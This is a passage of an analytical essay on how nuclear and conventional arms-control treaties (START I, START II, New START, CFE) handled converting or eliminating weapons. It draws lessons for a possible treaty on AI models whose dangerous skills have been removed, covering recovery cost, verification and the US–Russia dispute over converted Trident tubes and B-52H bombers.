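Under the earlier START I treaty, the owner of an unusual item had to wait for an agreed elimination procedure, and the item went on counting in the meantime. The standard procedure for eliminating a bomber included cutting off the tail section, which was impossible for an aircraft without one, such as the American B-2. The two governments recorded that nobody would eliminate such a bomber until their consultative commission had agreed on a suitable procedure. They made the same arrangement for mobile missiles with a liquid-fuelled stage.

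A veto over new procedures lets a rival keep an owner's weapons counted by being slow or difficult, but without a veto, the owner can spend years on a method that the rival never accepts. New START made the second problem harder because it kept the general requirement that the other side be able to confirm a conversion. An owner could follow paragraph 4 correctly and complete a conversion, and the other side could still say it was unable to confirm the result, as Russia later did about American work on Trident launch tubes and B-52H bombers.

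The case for letting owners devise procedures is stronger for AI models than it was for bombers, because methods of removing a skill change within months, so one written into a treaty would be unlikely to last. But nobody has had time to find a new method's weaknesses. A cautious treaty could let the developer proceed with the modification while keeping the modified model covered until the other parties had confirmed the result.

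### Lost, or too expensive to repair

New START treated a missile, launcher or bomber as eliminated if its owner had lost it in an accident or if it was "disabled beyond repair". The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that the second phrase includes cases in which high cost makes recovery or repair impractical. This is again the American understanding. A literal reading would cover very little, since a government with enough money can rebuild almost anything.

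Two accidents to B-2 bombers led to opposite judgements. In 2010 a fire badly damaged one on Guam, and the US Air Force spent almost four years returning it to service. Another caught fire after an emergency landing in Missouri in December 2022. The Air Force decided to retire it because repairs would be uneconomical, though engineers could probably have restored it at some price.

The test worked without a fixed percentage because accidents were rare and left evidence. Under START I, a state that lost an item had to report roughly where and when, and the circumstances if known. If an item was disabled, the state had to describe what had happened. A rival could compare these reports with its own satellite pictures. The rival also had little to fear if a state deliberately wrecked its own bombers to remove them from the treaty count.

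This is the only place where New START's exit rules, as the Americans read them, explicitly depend on the cost of restoring a capability. The equivalent for AI is *recovery cost*, the cost of restoring a removed capability as a share of the cost of building the base model. Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-weight model from the first section removes a dangerous skill that someone can restore by fine-tuning on a billion tokens. Counting only computation, the recovery cost is 1/15,000, or about 0.007 per cent. No reasonable reading of "beyond repair" would cover that skill. If the recovery cost were 60 per cent, there would be a respectable argument for treating the skill as gone. For recovery costs between these figures, words such as "considerable" and "impractical" give little guidance, and the parties could not argue over each of thousands of modified models as they might over a wrecked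 submarine.

The treaty required a converted bomber to be "incapable" of employing nuclear weapons. But mechanics with enough time could reverse the modification, and the treaty did not specify how much time and work that should take.

### START I and its separate limits

START I's procedures were far more detailed. To eliminate a silo, the owner gave 30 days' notice and moved all missiles, shipping containers and support equipment at least 1,000 metres away, so that satellites had a clear view. Once the owner opened or removed the silo door, it had 180 days to destroy the top of the silo, either by digging at least eight metres deep or by blasting at least six metres deep. The hole then had to stay open for another 90 days. Inspectors had no role, because both governments thought satellites could follow the whole process.

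Mobile missiles were easier to hide, so inspectors watched their destruction in person. They measured each missile and read its serial identifier first. This was difficult with Soviet missiles, which stayed sealed in their launch canisters. The Soviet side argued that the solid fuel could become unstable outside a controlled environment, and insisted as a matter of principle that a missile and its canister were inseparable. As a compromise, inspectors who could not identify a missile could look through a maintenance hatch or an opening cut for the purpose. The Soviet side could go further and remove the missile from its canister, but did not have to. Afterwards the team leader signed a report that the inspection was complete. The report did not commit the inspectors' government, which reached its own conclusion about compliance later.

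New START dropped many of START I's requirements. Silos had to stay in view for 60 days instead of 90, and inspectors examined the remains of solid-fuelled missiles instead of watching their destruction. The Congressional Research Service calls the newer provisions "far less demanding" and says they gave both countries more flexibility in how they reduced their forces. But they also gave each side less direct evidence of what the other had done.

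The treaties also differed in how they treated converted items. Under START I, converted items were still subject to limits. A bomber converted to carry only conventional weapons no longer counted against the main ceilings, but each side could have no more than 75 such bombers, training bombers and "former heavy bombers" (aircraft stripped of their weapons) combined. The cap limited how many bombers a state could keep outside the main count and perhaps bring back in a crisis. New START had no such cap, so a state could in principle convert its whole bomber force and keep flying it.

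A separate limit would work poorly for AI models if copying them costs nothing, but the idea behind it still applies. A modified model could move from the category with the strictest duties to one with lighter duties, such as registration and occasional retesting, instead of falling outside the treaty.

### START II: changing the mission instead of the aircraft

START II, the 1993 *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, never entered into force. It contained one conversion rule that was stricter than START I's and one that was much looser. The stricter rule required Russia to eliminate its silos for the SS-18, the largest Soviet missile, except for up to 90 that it could convert to hold a smaller missile with a single warhead. Each converted silo had to have five metres of concrete in the bottom and, near the top, a ring no more than 2.9 metres across that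 nobody could remove without destroying it. The SS-18 is about three metres wide, so it would no longer have fitted, and an inspector could have confirmed this by measuring the ring.

The looser rule let each side "reorient" up to 100 heavy bombers to a conventional role without altering their ability to carry nuclear weapons. No conversion procedure was necessary. Instead the owner had to accept conditions on how it used the aircraft:

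- it gave 90 days' notice and chose only bombers that had never counted under START I as carriers of long-range nuclear cruise missiles;
- it based them apart from nuclear bombers and at least 100 kilometres from any store of nuclear weapons for bombers;
- it used them only for non-nuclear missions, and their crews could not train for nuclear ones;
- it gave them some difference that satellites could observe and inspectors could see.

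The United States had the B-1B in mind. START II would have counted each nuclear bomber as the number of weapons it was actually equipped to carry, which was 16 for a B-1B. Ninety B-1Bs would have counted as 1,440 warheads, about two-fifths of the treaty's upper limit of 3,500, but they would not have counted toward that limit once reoriented.

A state could return a reoriented bomber to its nuclear role after another 90 days' notice. It could never reorient that bomber again, which stopped it from repeatedly moving the same aircraft in and out of the count.

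Reorientation depended on how a bomber was used. A B-1B with a conventional crew at a conventional base could still have carried nuclear bombs, so a rival would have relied on warning from aircraft moving or bombs leaving storage. Such warning was plausible because bombers and bombs are large. A similar rule for AI would let a developer keep a dangerous skill in a model and promise to use the model only for harmless work. Moving a model's file between computers gives no comparable warning, so a treaty would probably have to place much more weight on what the model can do.

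### The B-1B leaves as a type

The Air Force ended the B-1B's nuclear mission in 1997. Under START I, each nuclear-equipped B-1B still counted as one warhead, because changing a bomber's mission did not count as converting it. Even if the Air Force had converted the bombers, the treaty's cap of 75 non-nuclear heavy bombers was too low to cover the early fleet of more than 90 B-1Bs.

Physical conversion began in 2007 and finished in early 2011, as New START came into force. Mechanics welded a metal sleeve into one of the attachment points for each external pylon, so that nobody could fit the pylons designed for nuclear cruise missiles. They also removed the cable connectors that carried the arming signal to nuclear weapons in the weapons bays. Neither change affected the aircraft's ability to drop conventional bombs.

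Under New START, a bomber type left the treaty's limitations once its owner had eliminated or converted the last nuclear-equipped bomber of that type. The B-1B met this condition because the United States converted every one, though a separate agreed statement added some checks specific to the B-1B after that point. Some B-52Hs kept their nuclear role, so the converted ones remained in the database and had to be distinguishable from them.

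New START similarly stopped covering a whole type of ICBM or SLBM when the owner had eliminated or converted all the launchers intended for it. This included any missiles still in storage, which posed little immediate threat without a launcher.

Converted AI models would usually exist alongside unconverted ones, as converted B-52Hs do with nuclear ones. Converting a bomber leaves one fewer nuclear bomber, but fine-tuning or pruning a model produces a second file and leaves the first unchanged. The dangerous version remains until somebody deletes every copy of it. A developer that had kept its base model private might be able to do this and invite others to check. If the model's weights are already public, nobody will ever find every unconverted copy.

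### Four submarines without ballistic missiles

In the 1990s the US Navy had 18 Ohio-class submarines, each with 24 tubes for ballistic missiles, and decided it needed only 14 of the submarines for nuclear missions. By 2008 it had rebuilt the four oldest to carry conventional Tomahawk cruise missiles. Each rebuilt submarine could carry 154 Tomahawks, seven in each of 22 tubes, and its other two tubes became exits for divers and special forces.

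START I did not recognise this as a way out. To eliminate submarine launchers under that treaty, the owner had to cut the whole missile section out of the boat, or else remove the tubes together with the part of the hull they passed through. The Navy wanted to keep the tubes, so it did neither. The treaty therefore counted the four submarines as if they still carried Trident I missiles with six warheads each:

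4 submarines × 24 tubes × 6 warheads = 576 warheads.

The Trident I left service in 2005. For the last years of START I, this part of the American total consisted of missiles the Navy no longer deployed, counted as if they were on submarines already at sea with other weapons.

New START treated the tubes as incapable of launching ballistic missiles and left them out of its limits. In return, the United States showed Russia the converted launchers and gave it the right to a limited number of later inspections to check that the Navy had not changed them back. START I counted a tube until it was cut out of the hull, while New START counted it only if it could still launch a ballistic missile. Although the submarines were the same under both treaties, the number of warheads counted for each one fell from 144 to zero.

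## When did a tank, trainer aircraft or helicopter stop counting?

The START treaties covered very expensive weapons owned by two governments. In the CFE Treaty, 22 governments agreed to limits that required removing tens of thousands of cheaper weapons, many of which had an obvious second use. A tank without its turret is a powerful tracked tractor, and student pilots can learn to fly in a fighter that no longer carries weapons. The negotiators therefore agreed on several ways for a machine to stop counting toward the limits while all or most of it stayed in use.

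*Reduction* was the treaty's general term for removing an item from the count. An item stopped counting when its owner had completed one of the listed procedures and sent the required notice. Each state had to complete a quarter of its reductions within 16 months of the treaty's entry into force, 60 per cent within 28 months and all of them within 40 months.

Most methods other than deliberate destruction had quotas. The percentages in this table are shares of a state's *maximum level*, the largest number of items it declared at signature that it would keep in a category.

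| Way out | What it applied to | Quota for each state |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction at a declared site | All five categories | None |
| Conversion to a civilian vehicle | Listed types of tank and armoured combat vehicle | Tanks: 5.7% up to 750, or 150 if greater. Armoured vehicles: 15% up to 3,000, or 150 if greater |
| Disarming | Seven models of trainer aircraft | 550 |
| Recategorisation | Multi-purpose attack helicopters | None |
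| Modification into a look-alike | The MT-LB armoured personnel carrier | None, but only within the 40 months |
| Static display | All five categories | 1%, or 8 items if greater |
| Use as a ground target | Tanks, armoured combat vehicles, self-propelled artillery | 2.5% of tanks and of armoured vehicles; 50 artillery pieces |
| Use for teaching on the ground | Combat aircraft, attack helicopters | 5% |
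| Use as a flying target | Combat aircraft | 200 |
| Accidental destruction | All five categories | 1.5% |

The quotas partly made up for weak verification. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis* of the treaty's reduction rules, the negotiators could not agree on a right to inspect the shooting down of target aircraft. They settled for requiring documentary evidence within 90 days and capping the number of aircraft destroyed this way at 200. The cap meant that a state could gain no more than 200 aircraft by cheating.

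### Damage that was meant to last

Except where it specified otherwise, the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (1990) required the owner to rule out an item's "further use or restoration for military purposes". The *Article-by-Article Analysis* calls this a critical provision, especially where compliance with the detailed procedures might be in question. New START's later test for converted bombers did not include a comparable ban on restoration.

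The CFE Treaty did not define how difficult restoration had to be, but the cuts it required give some idea. The owner of a howitzer had to destroy the breech, the closed rear end of the gun, as well as the tube, because mechanics could otherwise have restored some guns by fitting a spare tube to the old breech. For aircraft and rocket launchers, the treaty prohibited cuts along assembly joints, as New START later did for bombers.

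The owner also had to bring each item to the reduction site as a "complete assembly". For a tank, this meant the hull, turret and main gun joined together. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* explains that the rule stopped states from collecting parts of derelict tanks and presenting them as real tanks that had been disassembled. Without the rule, a state with 100 working tanks to reduce and a scrapyard full of old hulls and turrets could have cut up 100 sets of scrap, counted them as reductions and kept the working tanks undeclared.

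Inspectors could also tie the credit to a particular machine by recording its factory serial number or marking it themselves before the work began, then checking for that number or mark afterwards. The owner had to keep a register of serial numbers at the site. States could not refuse these inspections, which did not count towards any inspection quota.

Owners could keep parts that the protocol did not list. Several states insisted on salvaging aircraft wings, so the protocol required owners to present only the fuselage. Owners could also reuse the machine-gun turrets of armoured personnel carriers, but not tank turrets, which could have gone into new tanks.

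Under an AI treaty, a developer could present a weak model as the dangerous one, remove a skill it barely had, and claim that the treaty no longer covered the dangerous model. Other states would need a record of the covered model from before the modification to identify it, as a serial number identifies a tank.

### From tank to bulldozer

The protocol allowed states to convert nine types of vehicle to civilian use. Five were Soviet tanks, from the T-54 to the T-72, and one was the German Leopard 1. The other three were armoured vehicles for carrying infantry: the BMP-1, the BTR-60 and the OT-64. The Soviet Union was the main supporter of allowing conversion.

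The owner had to choose one of 14 purposes for each vehicle and notify the other states of its choice at least 15 days before the work began:

- general-purpose towing vehicles, and tracked ones for breaking ice;
- bulldozers, cranes and fire engines;
- quarry vehicles and vehicles for crushing minerals;
- oil-rig vehicles and vehicles for cleaning up oil and chemical spills;
- rescue vehicles and vehicles for evacuating casualties;
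- transport vehicles and power-unit vehicles;
- "environmental vehicles".

An army could use some of these converted vehicles, but the negotiators understood that the vehicles were for civilian use only, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*. The protocol also barred states from placing them in service with their conventional armed forces.

The tank quota seems to have been designed around the Soviet Union, whose overall maximum was 13,150 tanks. 5.7 per cent of that is 749.6, almost exactly the cap of 750. The minimum quota of 150 helped smaller armies, since a state with a maximum of 1,000 tanks could have converted only 57 under the percentage rule. For armoured combat vehicles, the cap of 3,000 was 15 per cent of 20,000, the most that any one state could hold.

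Converting a tank began with much the same cuts as destroying one. The table compares conversion with the original procedure for destruction by cutting. A *trunnion* is one of the two pivots on which the gun tilts up and down. The *final drives* are the last gears between the engine and the tracks.

| Part of the tank | Destruction by cutting | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Turret | Remove it | Remove it |
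| Breech | Weld it shut or cut its ring | Weld it shut or cut its ring |
| Gun tube | Cut it in two within 100 mm of the breech ring | Cut it in two within 100 mm of the breech ring |
| Trunnion | Cut through one and its mount | Cut through one and its mount |
| Hull | Cut two sections out of the rim that holds the turret | Cut away the top armour from the front to the middle of the turret opening, with the upper part of the sides and front |
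| Final drives | Cut out the sections of hull that contain their openings, on both sides | Leave them alone |

The *Article-by-Article Analysis* describes the aim of destruction as removing a tank's firepower, mobility and armour protection. Conversion removed the gun and much of the armour but left the final drives, because a bulldozer has to move. The cuts to the hull partly made up for this. The owner had to remove the side armour to at least 200 millimetres below the top of the hull, or 100 on the T-64 and T-72, and at least the upper third of the sloping front plate. Restoring the tank would have meant rebuilding the front of the hull and finding another turret.

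The tank stopped counting as soon as its owner had made these cuts and reported them, even if nobody had yet turned it into a bulldozer. The Soviet Union had argued for this rule so that it could meet its 40-month deadline more easily. The rule created a risk that half-converted tanks would sit in storage indefinitely.

The protocol dealt with the risk by keeping partly destroyed vehicles under the treaty's reporting rules, so the owner had to report their number and location until it finished converting them. If it decided not to finish, it had to destroy the vehicle by one of the ordinary methods. It had to finish or destroy tanks within the original 40 months, and armoured combat vehicles within 64. Other states could not inspect the final conversion work, but they could inspect the finished vehicles. No state had to accept more than ten of these inspections a year.

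A similar rule could work for an AI model that a developer wants to modify in stages. The model would leave the strictest category after an agreed first step, but the developer would still have to report it and would have to delete it if the rest of the work failed. With tanks, removing the turret and cutting away the front armour was enough to make them useless in battle. The first step for a model would likewise have to remove most of the skill being unlearned, because a model halfway through unlearning may still have nearly all of it.

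### Trainers with their wiring removed

A two-seat training version of a fighter normally counted as a combat aircraft, because the treaty counted every version of a listed type. The negotiators made an exception for seven models: the SU-15U, SU-17U, MiG-15U, MiG-21U, MiG-23U, MiG-25U and UIL-28. All were Soviet designs, so the exception mainly helped the eastern group. This list was final, but the states could add to the list of convertible tanks.

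Each state could take up to 550 of these aircraft out of the count, of which no more than 130 could be MiG-25Us. This was a generous allowance, equal to more than a tenth of the 5,150 combat aircraft that any one state could hold. An owner had to remove four groups of components:

- the fittings made for attaching weapons, including launching devices;
- the controls for selecting, arming and firing them;
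- the equipment for aiming and guiding them, unless it was also part of the navigation or flight controls;
- the electronic-warfare and reconnaissance equipment, with its antennae.

Some attachment points were part of the aircraft's structure and mechanics could not remove them, so the state had to make them unusable for weapons. It also had to remove the electrical wiring for the weapons or, if that was not technically practicable, cut sections out of it wherever mechanics could reach. The state could otherwise have kept the weapons equipment it had removed and plugged it back in.

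At least 42 days before disarming the first aircraft of each model, the owner had to send every other state a diagram of the weapon systems and a list of the parts it would remove. It also had to supply two photographs for each part, one with the part in place and one of the same spot with the part removed. Inspectors who later opened a panel on another aircraft of that model could compare what they saw with the photographs.

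The last step was certification, for which the owner gave 15 days' notice and listed each aircraft's serial number. Inspectors could then spend up to two days at the site, enter the cockpit and have the access panels taken off. The owner could skip disarming an aircraft that had never had the listed components, but still had to certify it.

A certified trainer no longer counted towards the limit on combat aircraft, but its owner still had to report it every year. Inspectors who came across it at an air base could ask to look behind the panels again, so they could check for re-conversion long after the original work.

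The diagrams and photographs helped because everybody knew which parts an aircraft needed to fire a missile. An AI developer could supply a similar record of a model before and after modification, with its test results and a description of the changes. But engineers generally cannot identify the weights that hold a particular skill the way mechanics can identify an aiming computer, so a low test score is much weaker evidence of removal than a missing part.

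### Helicopters that kept their guns

The treaty limited *attack helicopters*, which it defined as those able to use guided weapons through an integrated aiming system. *Specialised* attack helicopters, such as the American AH-64 Apache, were designed mainly to use these weapons. *Multi-purpose* attack helicopters, such as the British Lynx or the Soviet Mi-8, were designed for several military jobs and could also use them. The treaty set no numerical limit on a third category, *combat support helicopters*.

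An owner could move a multi-purpose attack helicopter into the category the treaty did not limit by removing the fittings for guided weapons and the whole aiming system, including its wiring. The rules on documents and certification were almost the same as for trainers. Each helicopter also had to carry its original serial number, permanently stamped into a main part of the airframe, so that the owner could not show inspectors one machine and fly another under its number.

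The converted helicopter could still carry guns, unguided rockets and bombs, because the treaty's definition of a combat support helicopter allowed them. Conversion removed one precisely defined capability, the use of guided weapons. The helicopter was still dangerous, but no quota applied to it, because the negotiators had decided to limit only helicopters with that capability.

Specialised attack helicopters could not leave the count in this way. All versions of a specialised type counted, whatever equipment they carried. The Soviet Union obtained one exception for the Mi-24, its main attack helicopter. The Soviets could keep up to 100 of the R and K versions outside the limit if they were equipped for reconnaissance, spotting, or taking chemical, biological or radiological samples. Any above 100 counted as attack helicopters "regardless of how they are equipped". After the Soviet Union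 broke up, eight of its successor states shared the allowance.

A hundred-and-first Mi-24R would have counted even if it was identical to the hundred exempt ones. The Mi-24R was so similar to the attack version that a mistake about its equipment would matter, and the cap limited the harm such mistakes could do. A treaty on AI models would lack this safeguard, because one wrongly exempted model can be copied a million times. Its tests would therefore have to be more reliable.

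### Look-alikes and what was inside them

States had to report look-alikes, such as command posts, radio vehicles and mortar carriers, but did not have to limit them. A vehicle qualified as a look-alike only if it had no cannon or gun of 20 millimetres or more and could not carry an infantry squad. Some look-alikes on the treaty's list were still armed with MILAN anti-tank missiles.

The treaty dealt with the resemblance by requiring states to show the interior. For ordinary equipment, each state supplied side, front and top photographs of a representative vehicle. For look-alikes, it also had to supply an interior photograph showing the feature that set the vehicle apart. Inspectors who found a look-alike at a base could have its doors and hatches opened and look in from outside. The crew could cover sensitive equipment, but the inspectors had the right to determine for themselves that the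 vehicle could not carry a squad.

Most look-alikes were built as look-alikes. The exception was the MT-LB, a light Soviet armoured vehicle, which the treaty allowed owners to convert into one during the reduction period. Mechanics removed the squad's left-hand seats and welded an ammunition rack to the side and floor at six or more points. They could do this at an ordinary base instead of a reduction site.

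A workshop could probably have reversed the change quickly by cutting the welds and putting the seats back. The equivalent for an AI model would be a modification that takes very little effort to undo. The change also fell well short of the general standard, since the army could keep using the vehicle. The negotiators could tolerate this because the treaty still covered the vehicle. Its owner still had to report where it was, and an inspector could look through a hatch to see whether the seats were back.

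This is probably the closest CFE precedent for a modified model whose lost skill someone could easily restore. It supports moving such a model to a category with lighter duties, but the examination would be the weak point, because refitting the seats visibly changed a vehicle whose location was known, while a developer could restore a model's skill in a private copy and keep showing inspectors the modified one.

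### A dispute settled partly with welding

The MT-LB rule helped settle a serious dispute before the treaty entered into force. The Soviet Union had claimed that the limits did not apply to equipment in its coastal defence and naval infantry units. The other signatories rejected this because the treaty's exceptions did not mention such units. On 14 June 1991 the Soviet government made a legally binding promise to reduce its forces by 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 pieces of artillery, the numbers those units had held when the treaty was signed.

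The Soviet Union promised to destroy the artillery, and to destroy the tanks or convert them into civilian equipment. It would destroy or convert 972 of the armoured vehicles and modify the other 753, all MT-LBs, into look-alikes by removing seats and welding in racks. The army could keep these look-alikes, which made up about 44 per cent of the cut in armoured vehicles.

The agreement also set a looser standard for some of the equipment. The Soviet Union could move half of the tanks, half of the artillery and half of the 972 vehicles out of the treaty's area if it destroyed or converted an equal number of items outside the area. It did not have to follow the protocol's detailed rules for cutting up those items, but it did have to provide "sufficient visible evidence" that they were destroyed or militarily unusable. The other 21 signatories accepted the package as a satisfactory basis for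 ratifying the treaty.

These figures are what states promised, and there is much less public evidence of what they later converted. Simonet's total of more than 72,000 pieces of equipment eliminated does not show how many tanks became bulldozers or how many trainers lost their weapons. Governments had the details, because states had to report which procedures they used and how many items they reduced. But the treaty barred them from publishing information from inspections without the inspecting state's consent, and the proceedings of the Joint Consultative Group were normally confidential.

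The evidence on how burdensome the agreed procedures were is indirect. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, some states with many items to reduce feared that the procedures would be burdensome, so they insisted on a way to propose other procedures after the treaty entered into force.

### One objection was enough

Any state could propose a new reduction procedure, but no state received credit for using it until the Joint Consultative Group approved it. The Group decided by consensus, which the treaty defined as the absence of any objection, so any one of the 29 states that had joined by the end of 1992 could block a proposal. New START later gave neither side such a veto.

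The veto did not stop the Group from acting. On 11 May 1993, six months after the treaty entered into force, the Joint Consultative Group approved additional ways to destroy tanks and armoured combat vehicles. Several were easier than the original ones:

- The owner of a tank could cut one section out of the turret rim instead of two.
- It could cut out one final-drive section instead of both.
- It could cut a slot at least 150 millimetres long in the gun tube, up to a metre from the breech ring, instead of cutting the tube in two near the breech.
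- When using explosives, it no longer had to put charges in four prescribed places, as long as the explosion produced the listed damage.

An owner that took the easier choice for both the rim and the drives had two fewer sections of armour to cut out of each tank. The tank was still disabled, since it could not drive normally with one track, but anybody who wanted to restore it would have had less to replace. The Group had in effect accepted that tanks would be cheaper to restore in return for making them cheaper to destroy.

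On 12 October 1993 the Joint Consultative Group added the PT-76, a light amphibious tank, to the list of vehicles that states could convert to civilian use. Its separate procedure for the PT-76 required the owner to remove the side armour to a depth of 100 millimetres, compared with 300 in the original rule for armoured combat vehicles. The treaty classed changes to the list as minor technical matters, so the states did not have to ratify them.

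These decisions show that a large group of states can adapt technical rules by consensus, at least when most of them want the reductions to go ahead. But the decisions took months and dealt with vehicles whose designs had hardly changed for decades, while unlearning methods change much faster.

The Group's other task was to deal with doubts about individual items. After certifying a disarmed trainer or a recategorised helicopter, the owner notified the other states. If none of them reported an "ambiguity" within 30 days, the procedure was complete, whether or not anyone had inspected the aircraft. If a state did report one, the aircraft still counted until the states resolved the matter. Similar rules, without the 30-day period, applied to items lost in accidents and to aircraft shot down as targets.

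The time limit protected the owner from objections raised years later. Other states were protected from a doubtful conversion because the aircraft still counted until the ambiguity was resolved. However, the protocols set no deadline for resolving it and didn't say who would decide. If the states took the question to the Group, the state that had objected could block the decision. It could therefore keep an aircraft in the count indefinitely, even without a good reason.

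No such rule applied to tanks. A tank stopped counting once its owner had made the listed cuts and sent the notice, and a state that doubted the result had to raise it as a question of compliance. The difference makes sense because it is easier to see that a turret is missing than to judge the state of an aircraft's wiring.

A modified AI model is more like the aircraft. If other states could object within a fixed period and the model stayed covered in the meantime, its developer would have good reason to supply convincing evidence early. But governments would also have commercial reasons to object to a rival country's models. A treaty that borrowed the CFE rule would need to add provisions that the CFE negotiators left out, such as a deadline for settling objections or a technical panel that could overrule them.

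## What happened when Russia did not accept American conversions?

Under the CFE Treaty, an aircraft whose wiring was in doubt continued to count toward the treaty's limits until the states resolved the question. New START had no such rule. When Russia doubted some American conversions, the United States still left the converted items out of its count.

Russia had complained about the conversions before, but in February 2018, when both sides had to be within the limits, it said openly that the United States had got there partly by improper means. It objected to the exclusion of:

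- 56 launch tubes for Trident II missiles, four on each of the Navy's 14 ballistic-missile submarines;
- 41 B-52H bombers;
- four "training silos" at American ICBM bases.

These 101 items equaled about an eighth of the ceiling of 800 launchers and bombers. The tubes held no missiles, so they affected only that ceiling. Each bomber still in service would also have counted as deployed, adding one to the total under the ceiling of 700 and one to the warhead total.

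Some of the 41 bombers were in storage. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force would also convert 12 B-52Hs stored in Arizona to save them from destruction under the treaty. Together with the 30 conventional-only aircraft now in service, they bring the total to 42, one more than the Russian figure.

### What the mechanics did

A gas generator at the launch tube builds up pressure that throws a Trident missile out of the water before the missile's engine starts. According to Pavel Podvig, an independent analyst of Russian nuclear forces who looked into the dispute in April 2018, the US Navy removed the gas generators from the 56 tubes and bolted the covers shut. The tubes stayed the same size.

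The best public description of the work on the bombers comes from a letter that Russian officials sent to Washington in 2018 and *The Wall Street Journal* later published. According to the letter, as quoted in TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*, mechanics removed the switch that enables nuclear weapons by code, the box that connected it and some cable connectors. They also fitted a plate to block the switch's use and capped the loose bundles of wire.

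Russia therefore knew in some detail what the Americans had done to the bombers. It complained that these steps did not establish what the United States said they did.

The training silos raised a different question, because the United States did not claim to have converted them. New START required the parties to report "silo training launchers", which it defined as full-scale silo launchers used for training. The United States said its four silos were not launchers, because they were replicas that could not launch a missile. Russia replied that the treaty had no category called "training silos" and that the Americans had renamed something they had to declare. Podvig largely agreed with the United States, since "full-scale" does seem to imply an ability to launch. But the United States had reported the same silos as training launchers under START I, and he thought it should show why they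 no longer qualified. That would have been easy, because one of the bases had offered the public a tour of its training silo.

### The two arguments

Russia's argument about the tubes and bombers went roughly like this:

1. A converted item leaves the count only if it has become incapable of launching an SLBM or employing nuclear weapons, and only if the other side can confirm this.
2. American mechanics could put the missing parts back.
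3. Russia cannot confirm that an item is incapable if its owner could restore it in this way.
4. The tubes and bombers therefore still count.

The American argument was:

1. The treaty requires a converted item to be incapable, and it lets the owner choose among several procedures.
2. No provision requires the change to be irreversible.
3. While the treaty is in force, Russian inspectors can examine the tubes and bombers and detect a reversal.
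4. The items therefore stop counting when the procedure is complete, and would count again if somebody reversed it.

As Podvig understood it, the United States did not dispute that the work on the tubes was reversible. The two countries mainly disagreed over Russia's third premise, that an item which could be restored might still work. A B-52H without its arming equipment cannot use a nuclear weapon today, even if a crew could reinstall the equipment next month.

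Earlier treaties favour the American reading. Washington and Moscow explicitly required permanent changes in START II's rule on SS-18 silos and in the CFE Treaty's ban on restoration, but not in New START's rules for converted launchers and bombers. Russia's right to re-inspect the four cruise-missile submarines also supports this reading, since there would have been little reason for later checks if a conversion had to be irreversible. But the governments had agreed on those checks in advance for four particular submarines, so they are weak evidence about the other 14.

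Russia's better point is about the word "confirm". If an owner can carry out a procedure, demonstrate it, and then exclude the item whatever the other side concludes, the other side can only watch. Podvig also saw that when a procedure was ambiguous, the treaty required the owner to give a demonstration but did not require that it convince the other side.

Podvig at first thought that Russia was probably right about the submarines. A tube could take a missile again once mechanics had replaced the generator and unbolted the cover, so he considered it more like an empty launcher, which would still count towards the limit of 800. He suggested that the Navy should fill the tube with concrete, or do something similar, to remove it from the count. He was more lenient about the bombers because he thought that no bomber conversion is truly irreversible and that there are other ways to tell whether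 an aircraft has a nuclear role.

Podvig then added a correction after a reader pointed him to the Protocol's list of procedures for submarine launchers. The listed methods include making the tube too short or too narrow for any missile, as the concrete would have done, and removing equipment needed for launching. The owner could use either. Podvig concluded that Russia's argument was perhaps weaker than he had thought, but he still believed Russia had a point.

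Russia had agreed in 2010 that removing equipment could be enough, but it had not given up its right to confirm the result.

As Podvig understood it, one reason the treaty did not prescribe more exact procedures was that Russia itself had complained about the cost of conversion and elimination under START I.

American senators had evidently worried that Russia's procedures, too, might remain ambiguous even after a demonstration. When the Senate approved New START in December 2010, it required a yearly report on whether any conversion or elimination procedure had produced ambiguities that could defeat the treaty's purpose. The report had to list any procedure that Russia had demonstrated in the Bilateral Consultative Commission but that remained ambiguous.

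### Talks without a settlement

The commission was the forum for resolving the dispute, but the governments never announced a solution. According to Podvig, they considered a joint statement in 2017 that would have recorded their disagreement, but something went wrong. It is unclear whether the Air Force made further changes to the B-52Hs to address the Russian complaints.

Russia then tied the issue to the future of New START, which was due to expire in February 2021 unless both sides extended it. According to the Congressional Research Service, a document that Putin gave Trump at their Helsinki summit in July 2018 proposed extending the treaty once the two sides had resolved "existing problems" with implementation. In March 2019, the Russian ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Antonov, said that Russia would not discuss an extension until the United States had dealt with its concerns about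 conversion. By November, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov was warning that the commission had only two more meetings before the treaty expired.

The two governments extended the treaty in 2021 anyway, without changing the conversion rules. Russia had apparently decided that a treaty with 101 disputed items was better than no treaty. This was reasonable, since the United States could have added many warheads to its existing missiles even without the disputed tubes.

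By then the American argument had a practical weakness, because its third premise relied on inspections, which had stopped in 2020. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty*, which covers 2024, states that Russia had failed to allow inspections since 2022. On 28 February 2023 Russia gave notice that it was suspending the treaty and stopped sending data and notifications, including those about conversions. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and proposed an emergency session of the commission in March, but Russia refused. The United States then withheld its own data and, from June, its notifications.

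Russia lost the means of detecting a reversal partly because of its own decisions. But inspectors had no access to the tubes or bombers for the last five years of the treaty, and the treaty did not specify what should happen to a reversible conversion when inspections stopped.

The US State Department similarly could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 warheads throughout 2024. It thought Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number for part of the year. It said satellites could not replace the missing inspections and data.

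The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that in September 2025 Russia offered to observe the treaty's limits for a year after it expired, without verification. Trump said that the idea sounded good but apparently did not answer before the deadline. Russia had objected for years to American conversions it could not confirm, so its willingness to go without verification may mean that it cared less about the tubes and bombers themselves than about having a complaint to bargain with. The offer could also mean that Russia preferred unverified limits to none.

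### Plans to restore the bombers

The treaty's expiration on 5 February 2026 removed the legal obstacle to reversing the conversions. American preparations had begun by 2023, when a congressional commission on nuclear strategy called for plans to return some B-52Hs to a nuclear role and reopen the submarine tubes, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight*.

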